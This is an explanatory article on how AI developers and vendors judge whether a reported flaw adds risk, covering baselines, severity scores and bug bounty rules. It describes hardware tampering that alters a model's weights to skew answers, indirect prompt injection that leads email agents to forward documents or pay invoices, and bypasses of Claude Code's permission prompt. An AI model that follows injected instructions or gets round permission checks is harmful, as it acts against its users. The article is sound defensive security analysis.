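# How AI developers judge whether a newly found vulnerability adds risk, and what that means for disclosure

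## What does it mean to say that a flaw adds no new risk?

When outside researchers report a security flaw to a company that builds AI products, the company has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether to fix it and whether to tell the public. One reason for rejecting a report is that the flaw adds no risk, meaning that attackers could do just as much harm without it. Companies also give other reasons that sound similar but mean something different.

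In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium used a computing platform made by the chip company NVIDIA to show that someone who tampers with the hardware running an AI model can change the model's answers. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the company had reviewed the scenarios and "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". CNN reported the exchange in a story that Scripps News carried. Both companies may well be right.

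Eclypsium altered the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. In one case, the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan became much higher. In another, a model's answer to a user with chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The researchers say the attack takes less than a minute, and the user notices nothing.

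To do this, an attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers attached to the server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a chip that takes over networking and security work from the main processor. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings, which CNN did not name, also have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can use direct memory access, an ordinary hardware feature that lets a device read and write a computer's memory without going through the main processor.

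### What NVIDIA denied

NVIDIA denied that the attack was new, and earlier work mostly supports this. Eclypsium's *Direct Memory Access Attacks* (2020) described attacks of this kind on laptops, servers and cloud systems, including some through network cards. *Thunderclap*, an academic study with authors at the University of Cambridge, described them as "known for many years". In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a conference talk from earlier in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael took over an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU as it started up and used it to attack the host server's memory. That talk also came from Eclypsium, so the industry had learned some of what it already knew in October from the same firm that was now reporting the attack.

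Damaging a model through its hardware also has a precedent. University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1% by flipping a single bit in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. But that attack wrecked the model, which an operator would probably notice, while Eclypsium chose which answers to change. That ability to choose was probably the new part of Eclypsium's work, if anything was, and the spokesperson's quoted remarks don't address it.

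NVIDIA's spokesperson pointed out that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The company did not deny that the attack works or that some of its customers run with the relevant protections off. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist, and added that their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used". Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor whom CNN asked to review the findings, saw no reason to doubt the results and called the attacks "fundamentally the same" as other direct memory access attacks.

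That qualification matters because a system can have a protection in place and still be vulnerable. The usual protection is an input-output memory management unit, which restricts the memory a device can access. *Thunderclap* tested how operating systems used these units and found that they didn't adequately protect against a device that behaved like a working network card. The study is several years old and doesn't show that NVIDIA's current protections fail.

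An old attack can also still work on many systems. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reported on a scan of 36,872 server-management interfaces on the public internet. Two thirds of them gave password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack offline) to anyone who requested them, because of a weakness catalogued in 2013. The security company runZero reports in *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* that it scanned 15,000 internet-facing BMCs and another 125,000 inside corporate networks, got hashes from three out of four, and cracked thousands. Its *Lights Out BMC Research* announced further flaws in BMCs from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others, and CNN named those flaws as a way into the systems that Eclypsium attacked. NVIDIA's own researchers have extracted a complete user database from BMC firmware. The industry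 therefore knew about weaknesses in BMCs, yet an attacker's chance of getting the access that Eclypsium assumed is still far from negligible.

Eclypsium sells monitoring for AI data centres, including their NVIDIA hardware, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with NVIDIA, because it belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025).

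### Four replies that are easy to confuse

NVIDIA replied that the kind of attack is known. A developer might instead reply that the attacker could already do the same harm, that the product is behaving as designed, or that nobody can fix the problem. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

In the claim "the class is known", "class" means a threat class, which is a general kind of attack. An instance is one particular flaw in one product. Prompt injection is a threat class in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads, and the model then acts against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect if the attacker plants them in a web page, email or document that the model later reads while working for someone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,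 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on AI, covers both forms, as the OECD notes in its summary.

An agent is a model that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger's message can make an email agent forward the user's tax documents. This flaw adds a large risk, even though it belongs to a well-known class of vulnerability called prompt injection. The stranger had no other way to get the documents, the developer never intended the agent to send them, and adding a confirmation step would stop it.

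"The attacker could already do this" is a claim about the baseline, meaning what an attacker could do without the new flaw, and how easily. Suppose a researcher finds a new way to trick an office chatbot into showing an employee the staff telephone list. The developer didn't intend this behavior and can fix it in an afternoon. But every employee can already open the same list on the company's internal website, so the flaw adds almost no risk, even though the technique is new.

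Developers can argue that many jailbreaks add no new risk. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it produce content its developer meant it to refuse. If the user could have found the same content with a search engine, the jailbreak may add little risk. In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is usually the user, so what the user could have looked up is irrelevant.

"The behaviour is by design" is a claim about what the developer promised. A threat model is the developer's statement of which attackers and attacks a product should withstand. A security boundary is a separation that the developer promises the product will enforce, such as the one between two customers' data. For example, a meeting assistant might email its summary to everyone on the original invitation, as described in its manual. A researcher then points out that someone whom the organiser removed an hour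 before the meeting still gets the summary. This behaviour is by design because the assistant works as documented, even though nobody had described this kind of leak before, the removed person had no other access to the discussion, and the developer could change the rule tomorrow.

Real threat models contain assumptions of this sort. NVIDIA's *Installation for DPU Mode* tells customers that a new BlueField device trusts the host server by default, and that they must turn off a particular connection to protect the device from the host. Eclypsium's attack ran in the other direction, from the DPU to the host. NVIDIA offers a security tool that reads the host's memory from the DPU to look for threats, so one could call that access "by design", but that doesn't mean NVIDIA intended to let an intruder use it to rewrite a model.

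The same question comes up whenever an agent gets new tools. Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. If a user connects an agent to a malicious tool, has the developer failed to enforce a boundary, or has the user made a bad choice? The answer depends on what the developer committed to protecting, and it doesn't establish how much harm the tool can do.

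"The flaw cannot be fixed" is a claim about remedies, and it has good support in the case of prompt injection. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions over the data it reads, or mark which text is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC expects prompt injection to "remain a residual risk", as The Record reported, and advises organisations to manage it through careful design and operation, which can mean limiting what they use the model for.

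But a flaw that nobody can fix may still be new and very harmful. Suppose customers of a speech-recognition service can reconstruct pieces of each other's recordings from tiny differences in response time. No one has seen such a leak before, the recordings can't be reached any other way, and the service promised to keep customers' data separate. Only new chips would fix it. Customers would be right to leave, even though the developer is correct that it has no fix.

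The risk a flaw adds is the expected harm with the flaw minus the expected harm without it, which is the baseline. Of the four replies, only "the attacker could already do this" is about that difference.

The other replies can support a claim about added risk if the developer supplies a missing premise. If nobody can close a whole class of vulnerabilities, patching one instance may achieve little because an attacker may find another. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how easily attackers can find a replacement in that particular product. Similarly, a known class is a reason to look for an existing route to the same harm, but someone still has to find the route and check that it works.

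NVIDIA could have argued that changing a model's answers adds little risk, because an intruder who controls a DPU and can rewrite a server's memory could presumably also steal data or crash the machine. I can't estimate the added risk without data on detection, but the harms clearly differ in kind, since operators notice a crashed server but may never notice one that gives bad medical advice. The spokesperson doesn't discuss this in the quoted remarks.

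### From submission to publication

NVIDIA did accept a report of a flaw in DCGM Exporter, its tool for monitoring the temperature, workload and health of the graphics processors in a server. That case shows how a vulnerability report is normally handled.

 

Researchers at the security company Lava found that anyone who could reach Nvidia's monitoring tool over a network could overload it without logging in, crashing the monitoring and possibly slowing AI work on the same machine. They counted more than 2,000 servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, exposing the tool to the internet, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*.

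Lava reported the flaw to NVIDIA. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the developer when to publish, so that a fix can come first. Some developers pay outside researchers for valid reports through a bug bounty, but NVIDIA's general reporting programme does not pay. The flaw must be original, meaning that nobody has reported or published it before. The report must include a working demonstration, an account of the damage an attacker could do and a proposed severity score, but it does not have to cover what an attacker could do without the flaw.

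The next step is triage, a first assessment of whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and who should act. In May 2026, NVIDIA's programme listed average times of under a week for triage and more than three weeks for a decision. Staff mark a flaw as a duplicate if the company already knew of it from its own tests. They also exclude flaws with "no realistic exploit scenario" and attacks that start from a compromised user account.

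An attacker who already controls an account can do whatever its owner can, so a flaw that requires such control may add little risk. But it may add a lot if it lets the attacker get from one account into everyone's. To tell these cases apart, someone at the developer has to work out what an attacker could already do without the flaw. In Lava's case, anyone who could reach an exposed tool could already see what hardware an organisation had and how heavily it used it. The flaw also let them crash the monitoring.

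Developers then score the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NVIDIA gave Lava's flaw 8.2, in the "high" band, because an attacker could easily exploit it over a network without an account or any action by a user. NVIDIA publishes only the base score, which describes the flaw itself, and advises customers to adjust it for their own systems. The base score is lower when an attacker needs privileges beforehand, so it partly reflects the attacker's starting point. But it doesn't account for other ways to cause the same harm, so a high score doesn't show that a flaw adds much risk.

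The score informs the decision about a fix. The baseline matters here too, because engineers gain little by fixing one flaw if attackers can do the same harm another way. Whether the class is known matters much less. The public record files Lava's flaw under CWE-770, a number in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, so its class was already known, but NVIDIA still fixed it.

A published vulnerability usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and administrators use to track it. NVIDIA reserved the number for Lava's flaw on 19 May 2026 and published the entry on 28 July, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026). Under its policy, NVIDIA assigns CVEs to flaws in its product code that it has resolved and whose fixes customers must download. In the same policy, NVIDIA warns that it may not address every issue it identifies. So if NVIDIA declines a report at triage, it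 assigns no CVE, and the programme's rules still forbid the researcher to publish without written permission.

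## How is added risk worked out?

Staff who reject a report because the flaw adds no risk have subtracted a baseline from the risk with the flaw, whether or not they wrote it down. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an email assistant to 100,000 people. Criminals already send these customers fake invoices, and a few customers pay. A researcher then reports that a stranger's message can influence how the assistant handles an invoice.

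### From a report to a number

Staff first establish the baseline, which is what a criminal could do to these users on the day before the report, and with how much effort. Here, a criminal could already send a fake invoice by ordinary email. Staff have to count the defences already in place, such as spam filters and the bank's fraud checks, because a route that filters nearly always block isn't much of an alternative. They also have to choose a date for the baseline, because if it includes last month's unrepaired flaw, this month's flaw will seem to add less risk.

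Next, staff list what the attacker must already have. In this case an email address is enough. Someone already logged in as the user could pay the invoice without the assistant's help.

Developers then state what the flaw newly allows, ideally as an outcome. "The assistant can pay a stranger's invoice without asking" is more useful for the comparison than "The assistant is open to prompt injection", which only names the threat class.

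Developers then estimate who the attack harms, how reliably it works, what resources the attacker needs, and how long the flaw will stay open. It is easy to misjudge who is harmed. A careful user who never opens a stranger's invoice was safe from the old fraud, but may not be safe if the assistant opens everything.

With those answers, staff can subtract:

**added risk = N × a × (s₁ × L₁ − s₀ × L₀)**

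N is the number of users, a is the share of users criminals attack in a year, s is the share of those attacks that succeed, and L is the loss from each successful attack. The subscript 1 marks values with the flaw open, and 0 marks baseline values.

Suppose criminals attack 2% of the users each year, or 2,000 people. The fraud works on 1% of them, so 20 people lose $500 each. The baseline is therefore $10,000 a year. The table compares it with three things the researcher might have found.

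| What a stranger's message can do | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm per year | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: arrive as an ordinary fake invoice | 1% | $500 | $10,000 | – |
| Get the invoice into the assistant's summary, which fools users no more often than before | 1% | $500 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Make the assistant pay the invoice itself | 20% | $500 | $200,000 | $190,000 |
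| Make the assistant give access to the user's savings | 1% | $20,000 | $400,000 | $390,000 |

The attack on savings works once in 100 tries, so a tester who tried it a few dozen times might never see it work. It still adds about twice as much risk as the attack that works one time in five.

The formula assumes a fixed attack rate, which is often wrong. Suppose the second route works no better than the first but takes a criminal one minute instead of an afternoon, so more criminals may use it. If the share of users attacked rises from 2% to 4%, expected harm doubles to $20,000, and a route that looked equivalent has added $10,000. When the rate may change, each side of the subtraction needs its own value of a.

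Attackers may also not know about the old method, or may find it awkward to switch to. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises both possibilities about AI models that criminals might misuse, and the same reasoning applies to flaws. For example, a method known to only three specialists is a poor baseline for what ordinary criminals can do.

The zero in the table also depends on criminals using one route or the other, or on both routes working on the same people. If criminals try both on everyone and the two succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1.99%, and the "equivalent" route adds $9,900 a year.

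Time enters more simply. These are yearly figures, so if the company closes the $190,000 flaw after three months, the flaw adds about $47,500.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with the misuse of language models, describes one way to estimate the numbers needed to work out added risk. It starts with how often similar events have happened, adds evidence from case studies and incident reports, and has experts in the field review the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows these steps for scenarios such as phishing and ransomware, and completes its estimate of the risk without AI before estimating how much AI adds.

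A triage team with a few days for each report can't do that, and a new product has no history of incidents. But rough numbers are often good enough. If the true success rate of the self-paying assistant were 4% instead of 20%, the flaw would still add $30,000 a year, three times the whole baseline. Cases where the added risk is near zero need careful estimates, and they are also the cases developers are most likely to reject.

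### The airtight hatchway

Long before they sold AI products, software companies argued about what an attacker must already have for an attack to work. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows developer at Microsoft, gave the best-known version of the argument in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2006).

Chen describes a program with a serious bug. Someone can make it run code of their choosing by typing a very long, carefully built file name. But a person who can type into the program can usually also write and run their own program, so they've gone to great trouble to do something they could do anyway. Chen compares them to a burglar who gets into a house by opening the windows from the inside.

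A bug becomes a security hole when it gives someone an ability they lacked, which security engineers call elevation of privilege. A stranger on the internet gains such an ability by getting code to run on someone else's computer, and an ordinary user does by getting code to run inside a service with higher privileges than their own. The same coding mistake can therefore add no risk in one program and a lot in another. In the formula's terms, the hatchway argument is a claim that s₁ × L₁ equals s₀ × L₀ because the attacker already had the ability the bug gives.

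A developer can accept Chen's hatchway argument in full and still fix the bug. Chen (2010) discusses a flaw that only an administrator could trigger, in a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. He writes that it "needs to be fixed" but isn't a security bug. Chen (2013) reaches the same conclusion about a file that forces the machine to restart but that only administrators can create.

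Reports of this kind are common enough to be a burden. Chen's September 2010 post lists some that Microsoft received, including one that began "On a compromised machine, you can…". In July 2026 Chen (2026) answered a report that an attacker could switch off two security features by changing settings that only administrators can change. He then realised he had already written a post about the same mistake.

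Microsoft has turned the argument into a rule. Its guide for rating security bugs says that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition", though they may still be reliability problems. To decide whether a flaw warrants a Windows update, Microsoft considers whether it violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature and whether it is severe enough. Staff can apply such a rule quickly, but they no longer check in each case whether the attacker had nothing left to gain.

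That check matters because a Windows administrator can't easily do everything that the kernel can. Microsoft says it draws no boundary between administrators and the kernel because administrators belong to the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which the security of the rest depends. Gabriel Landau, writing for the company Elastic, points out that Microsoft still defends this line, for example by blocking drivers that lack an approved signature or are known to be vulnerable. Those defences would have little purpose if administrators already had all the kernel's powers. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reports a related complaint from researchers at SafeBreach, who say Microsoft's narrow definition of a boundary leaves room for rootkits, hidden malicious software that can disable security controls.

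The North Korean group Lazarus already had administrator rights when it used a flaw of this type, CVE-2024-21338, to get into the Windows kernel in attacks that involved a rootkit. That it made the effort is good evidence that kernel access gave it something extra. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Avast sent Microsoft a working demonstration of the flaw in August 2023, and Microsoft released a patch in February 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft left a Windows kernel zero-day unpatched for six months* reports that Avast had told Microsoft that attackers were already using the flaw. The delay may have had several causes.

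In a comment on *The bogus CVE problem*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, wahern (2023) objects that proving a flaw gives an attacker nothing new is often harder than finding the flaw, and that vendors have strong incentives to claim this without proof. The source is only a reader's comment, but the logic seems right. A single example can show that a flaw gives an attacker something new, but showing that it gives nothing new requires going through everything an attacker might want and finding another way to get each thing.

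The hatchway argument doesn't apply in the invoice case, because the stranger can get text to the assistant but has no access to the user's account. Developers and researchers often disagree about what access an attacker already has when the product is an AI agent.

### The same comparison for whole models

In the early 2020s a similar argument broke out over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Critics warned that criminals would use them for scams, cyberattacks or weapons. Defenders replied that criminals could get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) tried to make the dispute more precise by borrowing from threat modelling in computer security. They used the term "marginal risk" for the risk that open models add beyond what criminals could already do with other tools.

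Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of any risk that open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The two steps about defences are a useful addition to the simple formula. A mail filter may catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that produces ten times as many may not cause ten times the harm. Defenders can also adapt after a release, so the risk measured on the first day may not last.

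Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They concluded that these six couldn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use models too, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had been making such images with photo editors for years, but an open model could be tuned to produce pictures of one particular person, and then people with no skill could use it. This was so much easier than photo editing that the existence of the older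 method did not make the added risk small.

The low rating for vulnerability searches dates from February 2024. It rested on an assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and models have improved enormously since. Reusing the rating now would require redoing the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the method provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

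Developers adopted the idea, and several changed what they compared against. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can usually know enough about a rival's model to do this.

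There is still no agreed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers' baselines as inconsistent. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any baseline. The framework also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new comparison, because people can modify an open model after its release and weaken its protections.

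### When correct arithmetic gives the wrong answer

Suppose the email assistant has two flaws, and either one lets a stranger's message make the assistant pay an invoice 20% of the time. Users lose $200,000 a year. If the company closes one flaw, criminals use the other and the loss stays the same, so each flaw adds no risk as long as the other exists. A company that fixes only flaws that add risk will fix neither, although closing both would save its users $190,000 a year.

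Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at their mine. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable.

The definition in Meta's February 2025 framework is open to the same problem. A model met the company's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models would meet the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one. However, Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

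The solution is to treat interchangeable flaws as a group and compare the risk when all of them are open with the risk when all of them are closed. A developer can do this when the flaws are in its own product, but it can't close a route that runs through a search engine or a rival's model. So "the attacker could do it another way" is a much better argument when the other way is outside the developer's control. A second flaw in the same product is a reason to fix both.

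Small increases cause a different problem because they compound. If the company accepts any flaw that raises expected harm by less than 10%, it will accept ten flaws in a row that each raise the harm by 8% over its current level. The first takes the yearly loss from $10,000 to $10,800, the second to $11,664, and the tenth to about $21,589, a total increase of 116%.

The limit failed because the baseline moved each time. Measured against the original $10,000, the second flaw would already have brought the total increase to 16.6%, and the company would have had to act. The same can happen with models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Repeated percentage increases compound in this way.

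*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers tend to conflate. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, so the paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use.

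A fixed baseline has its own drawback. After a few years, nobody can say with much confidence what criminals would be doing without the technology developed since it was set. This matters less for flaws in a single product, because the developer can use the product with no known flaws as the baseline and keep a running total of added risk.

Assessing features separately can understate their combined risk, the opposite of the error that duplicates can cause. Suppose one team lets the email assistant read the user's private files. The assistant can't send anything out, so the team finds no added risk. Another team lets a version without file access open web addresses. That version holds nothing private, so this team also finds no added risk. If one product has both features, a stranger's message might get the assistant to pass private information to an outside website.

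Each review was correct about the product it examined. Removing either feature in this pair, or adding a confirmation step between them, blocks the attack, so the developer can choose the easiest fix. Duplicate flaws are different, because closing only one leaves the attack possible. Noticing the pair is harder than fixing it, since a product with 20 features has 190 pairs, and some dangerous combinations need three or more features.

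Williams and colleagues think combinations are a problem for models too. They think a criminal would probably gain something extra from using two risky models together, since one may be good at what the other does badly.

### What severity scores measure

Most triage teams use a severity score, usually CVSS, rather than calculating added risk in dollars. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk".

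Users can supplement that score with threat metrics, such as whether attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, and environmental metrics, which describe a particular organisation's systems. If they add nothing, the calculation uses default values. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) offers a calculator that lets users add these details themselves.

Even a complete CVSS score leaves out the baseline. The two interchangeable flaws in the email assistant would get the same score, and finding the first would not lower the score of the second. This partly protects against the mistake with duplicates, because a company that fixed everything above a certain score would fix both.

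The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, presents EPSS as part of the context that CVSS lacks. EPSS helps estimate the attack rate a, which is the share of users whom criminals attack, but it only gives the probability of at least one attempt, which may fail. EPSS also works from CVE entries, so it has no score for a flaw that a developer declined to record.

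Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the single number with a decision tree. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains why the result should depend on who is making the decision. Suppose a software library has a dangerous flaw, and a company's product includes the library but never uses the faulty part. The library's CVSS base score is the same for both, even though the library's maker should fix the flaw quickly and the company probably has little to worry about.

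A supplier using SSVC considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how much they gain from it for their effort, how much control it gives them, and whether it endangers the public. An organisation that runs the software also considers how exposed its system is and how a failure would affect its essential work. Each then assigns one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. The US cybersecurity agency's own SSVC guide (CISA, 2022) also considers how widespread the affected product is.

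Much of this maps onto the formula. Evidence of exploitation and ease of automation help to estimate a. Exposure affects how many systems an attacker can reach. The impact categories describe L, including physical and psychological harm, which is hard to measure in dollars. CERT/CC also tells users to consider attacks that chain several vulnerabilities when they judge exposure, which helps a little to account for dangerous combinations.

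SSVC still omits the baseline term, s₀ × L₀, because it compares an attacker's benefit with the attacker's effort but not with what the attacker could get by another route. A flaw that criminals are already exploiting can therefore rank as "immediate" even if they could quickly switch to an equally good one.

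## What do developers' reporting rules count as new risk?

Severity scores leave out what an attacker could already do. Some of the rules that AI developers publish for outside researchers take this into account, usually in a list of reports that the developer won't reward.

These lists mostly come from bug bounty programs, so excluding an issue means only that the developer won't pay for reports of it. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for instance, a researcher whose report earns no money can still get public credit if the report leads to a fix. But the lists are often the only public statement of what a developer regards as a new problem.

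Microsoft's bounty rules refer to its severity guide for AI flaws, which security engineers call a bug bar. Google published criteria for AI reports in October 2023, within a programme for the abuse of its products. Two years later it moved AI flaws into their own programme, announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI added a "safety" bounty for AI problems that its older security bounty might not cover (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic revised its rules on the bounty platform HackerOne in May 2026.

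The table matches some of the developers' main restrictions to the four common replies: the class of vulnerability is known, the attacker could already do this, the behaviour is by design, or nobody can fix it.

| Developer | What it excludes or limits | Reply behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Categories for which it is investigating "broad mitigations" | Known class |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker | Attacker could already do it |
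| Microsoft | Extraction of the system prompt, a product's standing instructions to its model | By design |
| Google | Problems on a published list of known issues | Known class |
| Google, 2023 rules | Harm that is already possible with other tools | Attacker could already do it |
| OpenAI | Hijacking of an agent that works less than half the time | None of the four |
| OpenAI | Unlisted kinds of flaw with no discrete remedy | Cannot be fixed |
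| Anthropic | Further bounties for the same underlying issue | Known cause |
| Anthropic | Permission-prompt bypasses that a wider repair will fix | Known cause |
| Anthropic | File changes in a mode where the user accepts all edits | By design |

### Outcomes, clicks and reliability

Microsoft grades a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. The flaw is "critical" if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, it is "important", the next grade down. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

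The grading doesn't depend on how new the technique is, which seems right. Using an old trick to steal the contents of a mailbox counts as a critical flaw, and novelty doesn't make a flaw critical if all it does is change the tone of a summary. In the formula for added risk, the grading covers the outcome, which corresponds to the loss L₁, and the number of clicks, which affects the success rate s₁, but it leaves out the baseline, s₀ × L₀. A zero-click flaw would therefore still be critical even if criminals could already steal the same data with a phishing email.

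The grade only partly determines the payment. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a critical code-injection flaw in Copilot, but at most $8,000 for critical "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection. A submission that qualifies for several awards gets the highest, so a researcher whose injection leaks data may earn more by showing that it counts as "information disclosure", which pays up to $12,000.

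Google's 2023 criteria were also based on outcomes. Google accepted injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts or assets, and injections into tools whose output fed into decisions directly affecting victims. In the programme that followed, Google pays its top reward of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

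SecurityWeek also reports that the new programme excludes prompt injection, but that description is too broad. The explanation it quotes from Google is about "content-related issues". Google does reward reports of several outcomes that an injection can produce, such as sending a victim's data to a stranger. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only injections that change what the model writes.

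OpenAI added a reliability test for cases where a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Both harmful flaws in the earlier email assistant example would fail this test because they worked in only 20% and 1% of attempts, even though they added a large risk.

Attackers can also try again. If the attempts are independent, an attack that works 20% of the time has a 59% chance of working at least once in four messages. The announcement doesn't define an attempt, so a researcher could perhaps argue that the four messages are a single attack that meets the threshold.

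The rule does save a lot of work. Staff who try a 50% attack five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. For a 1% attack, they would need about 345 tries to have the same chance, and a long run of failures could also mean that the researcher was wrong. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to limit staff time, but it measures risk poorly. A developer could still save most of this work if it accepted a lower success rate when the researcher supplies logs of enough trials and the possible loss is large.

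OpenAI's other test is that a report must show "plausible and material harm" if an agent does something harmful that the rules don't list. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes a similar condition for the whole programme: an attacker must be able to abuse a fault in the product's design or implementation to cause material harm. Neither account gives a minimum amount of harm. A flaw that costs one person $500 is probably material, but it is less clear how OpenAI would treat one that costs 100,000 people ten cents each, although the total loss is $10,000.

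### Clauses that do use a baseline

Google's 2023 criteria had the most explicit baseline clause, which excluded using an AI product to do something harmful that was "already possible with other tools". One of its examples was finding a flaw in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find. The clause was still in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025. OpenAI's safety bounty has a narrower exclusion, for jailbreaks that only produce information that is easy to find with a search engine.

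The word "possible" in Google's wording is too broad because it covers both easy and difficult attacks. An analysis tool may list a thousand suspicious lines of code, and an expert can take days to find the dangerous one. If a chatbot finds it for a beginner in a minute, the harm was already possible, but far more people can now cause it. Google's abuse rules accounted for difficulty better in the grid that set rewards, up to $13,337, by impact and probability. When Google assessed probability, it considered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and whether the victim was likely to notice.

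Microsoft applies a baseline to leaks, though not to prompt injection. If an attacker can use a model to reconstruct records from its training data, Microsoft rates the flaw "important" when the data are confidential and "low" when they are public. The entry's example describes a copy that "would not have been possible without access to the model", which is very close to the definition of added risk. Microsoft likewise rates model theft critical if the weights are confidential and low if they are public, since anyone can already get public weights.

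Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, which follows the reasoning of Chen's airtight hatchway. People who plant instructions in their own session can usually just type what they want. That reasoning doesn't hold when the injection gets them something from the company, such as a feature they haven't paid for. Google's 2025 rules cover that case directly by accepting attacks that switch on server-side features without authorisation. Under Microsoft's rules, the researcher would have to show that the flaw belongs in some other category.

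### Known problems and repairs under way

Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes public flaws that Microsoft or the wider security community already knows about. It also excludes "patterns or categories" for which the company is actively investigating broad mitigations. This second exclusion covers much more, because a researcher can find an instance nobody has seen and still earn nothing if it falls into such a category.

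There is a decent argument for this. If engineers are about to change how Copilot handles all outside text, they won't learn much from one more example of hostile text getting through, and the company would be paying repeatedly for a single fix. But the reported vulnerability remains dangerous until the fix is released, and an investigation is an early step toward a fix. The bounty rules don't name the categories or set a time limit, so researchers can't tell in advance whether their work will qualify.

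Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command, and researchers kept finding ways to bypass this check. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic said it was working on a more general fix. It still welcomed reports of such bypasses, but would probably close them as duplicates "if they will be fixed by this effort".

That condition makes the clause better than Microsoft's, since a researcher can still earn a reward for a bypass that the repair would miss. But only Anthropic can check the condition, because outsiders haven't seen the repair. "Duplicate" is also an odd word here, since it normally means that somebody has already reported the same flaw, and this researcher may be the first.

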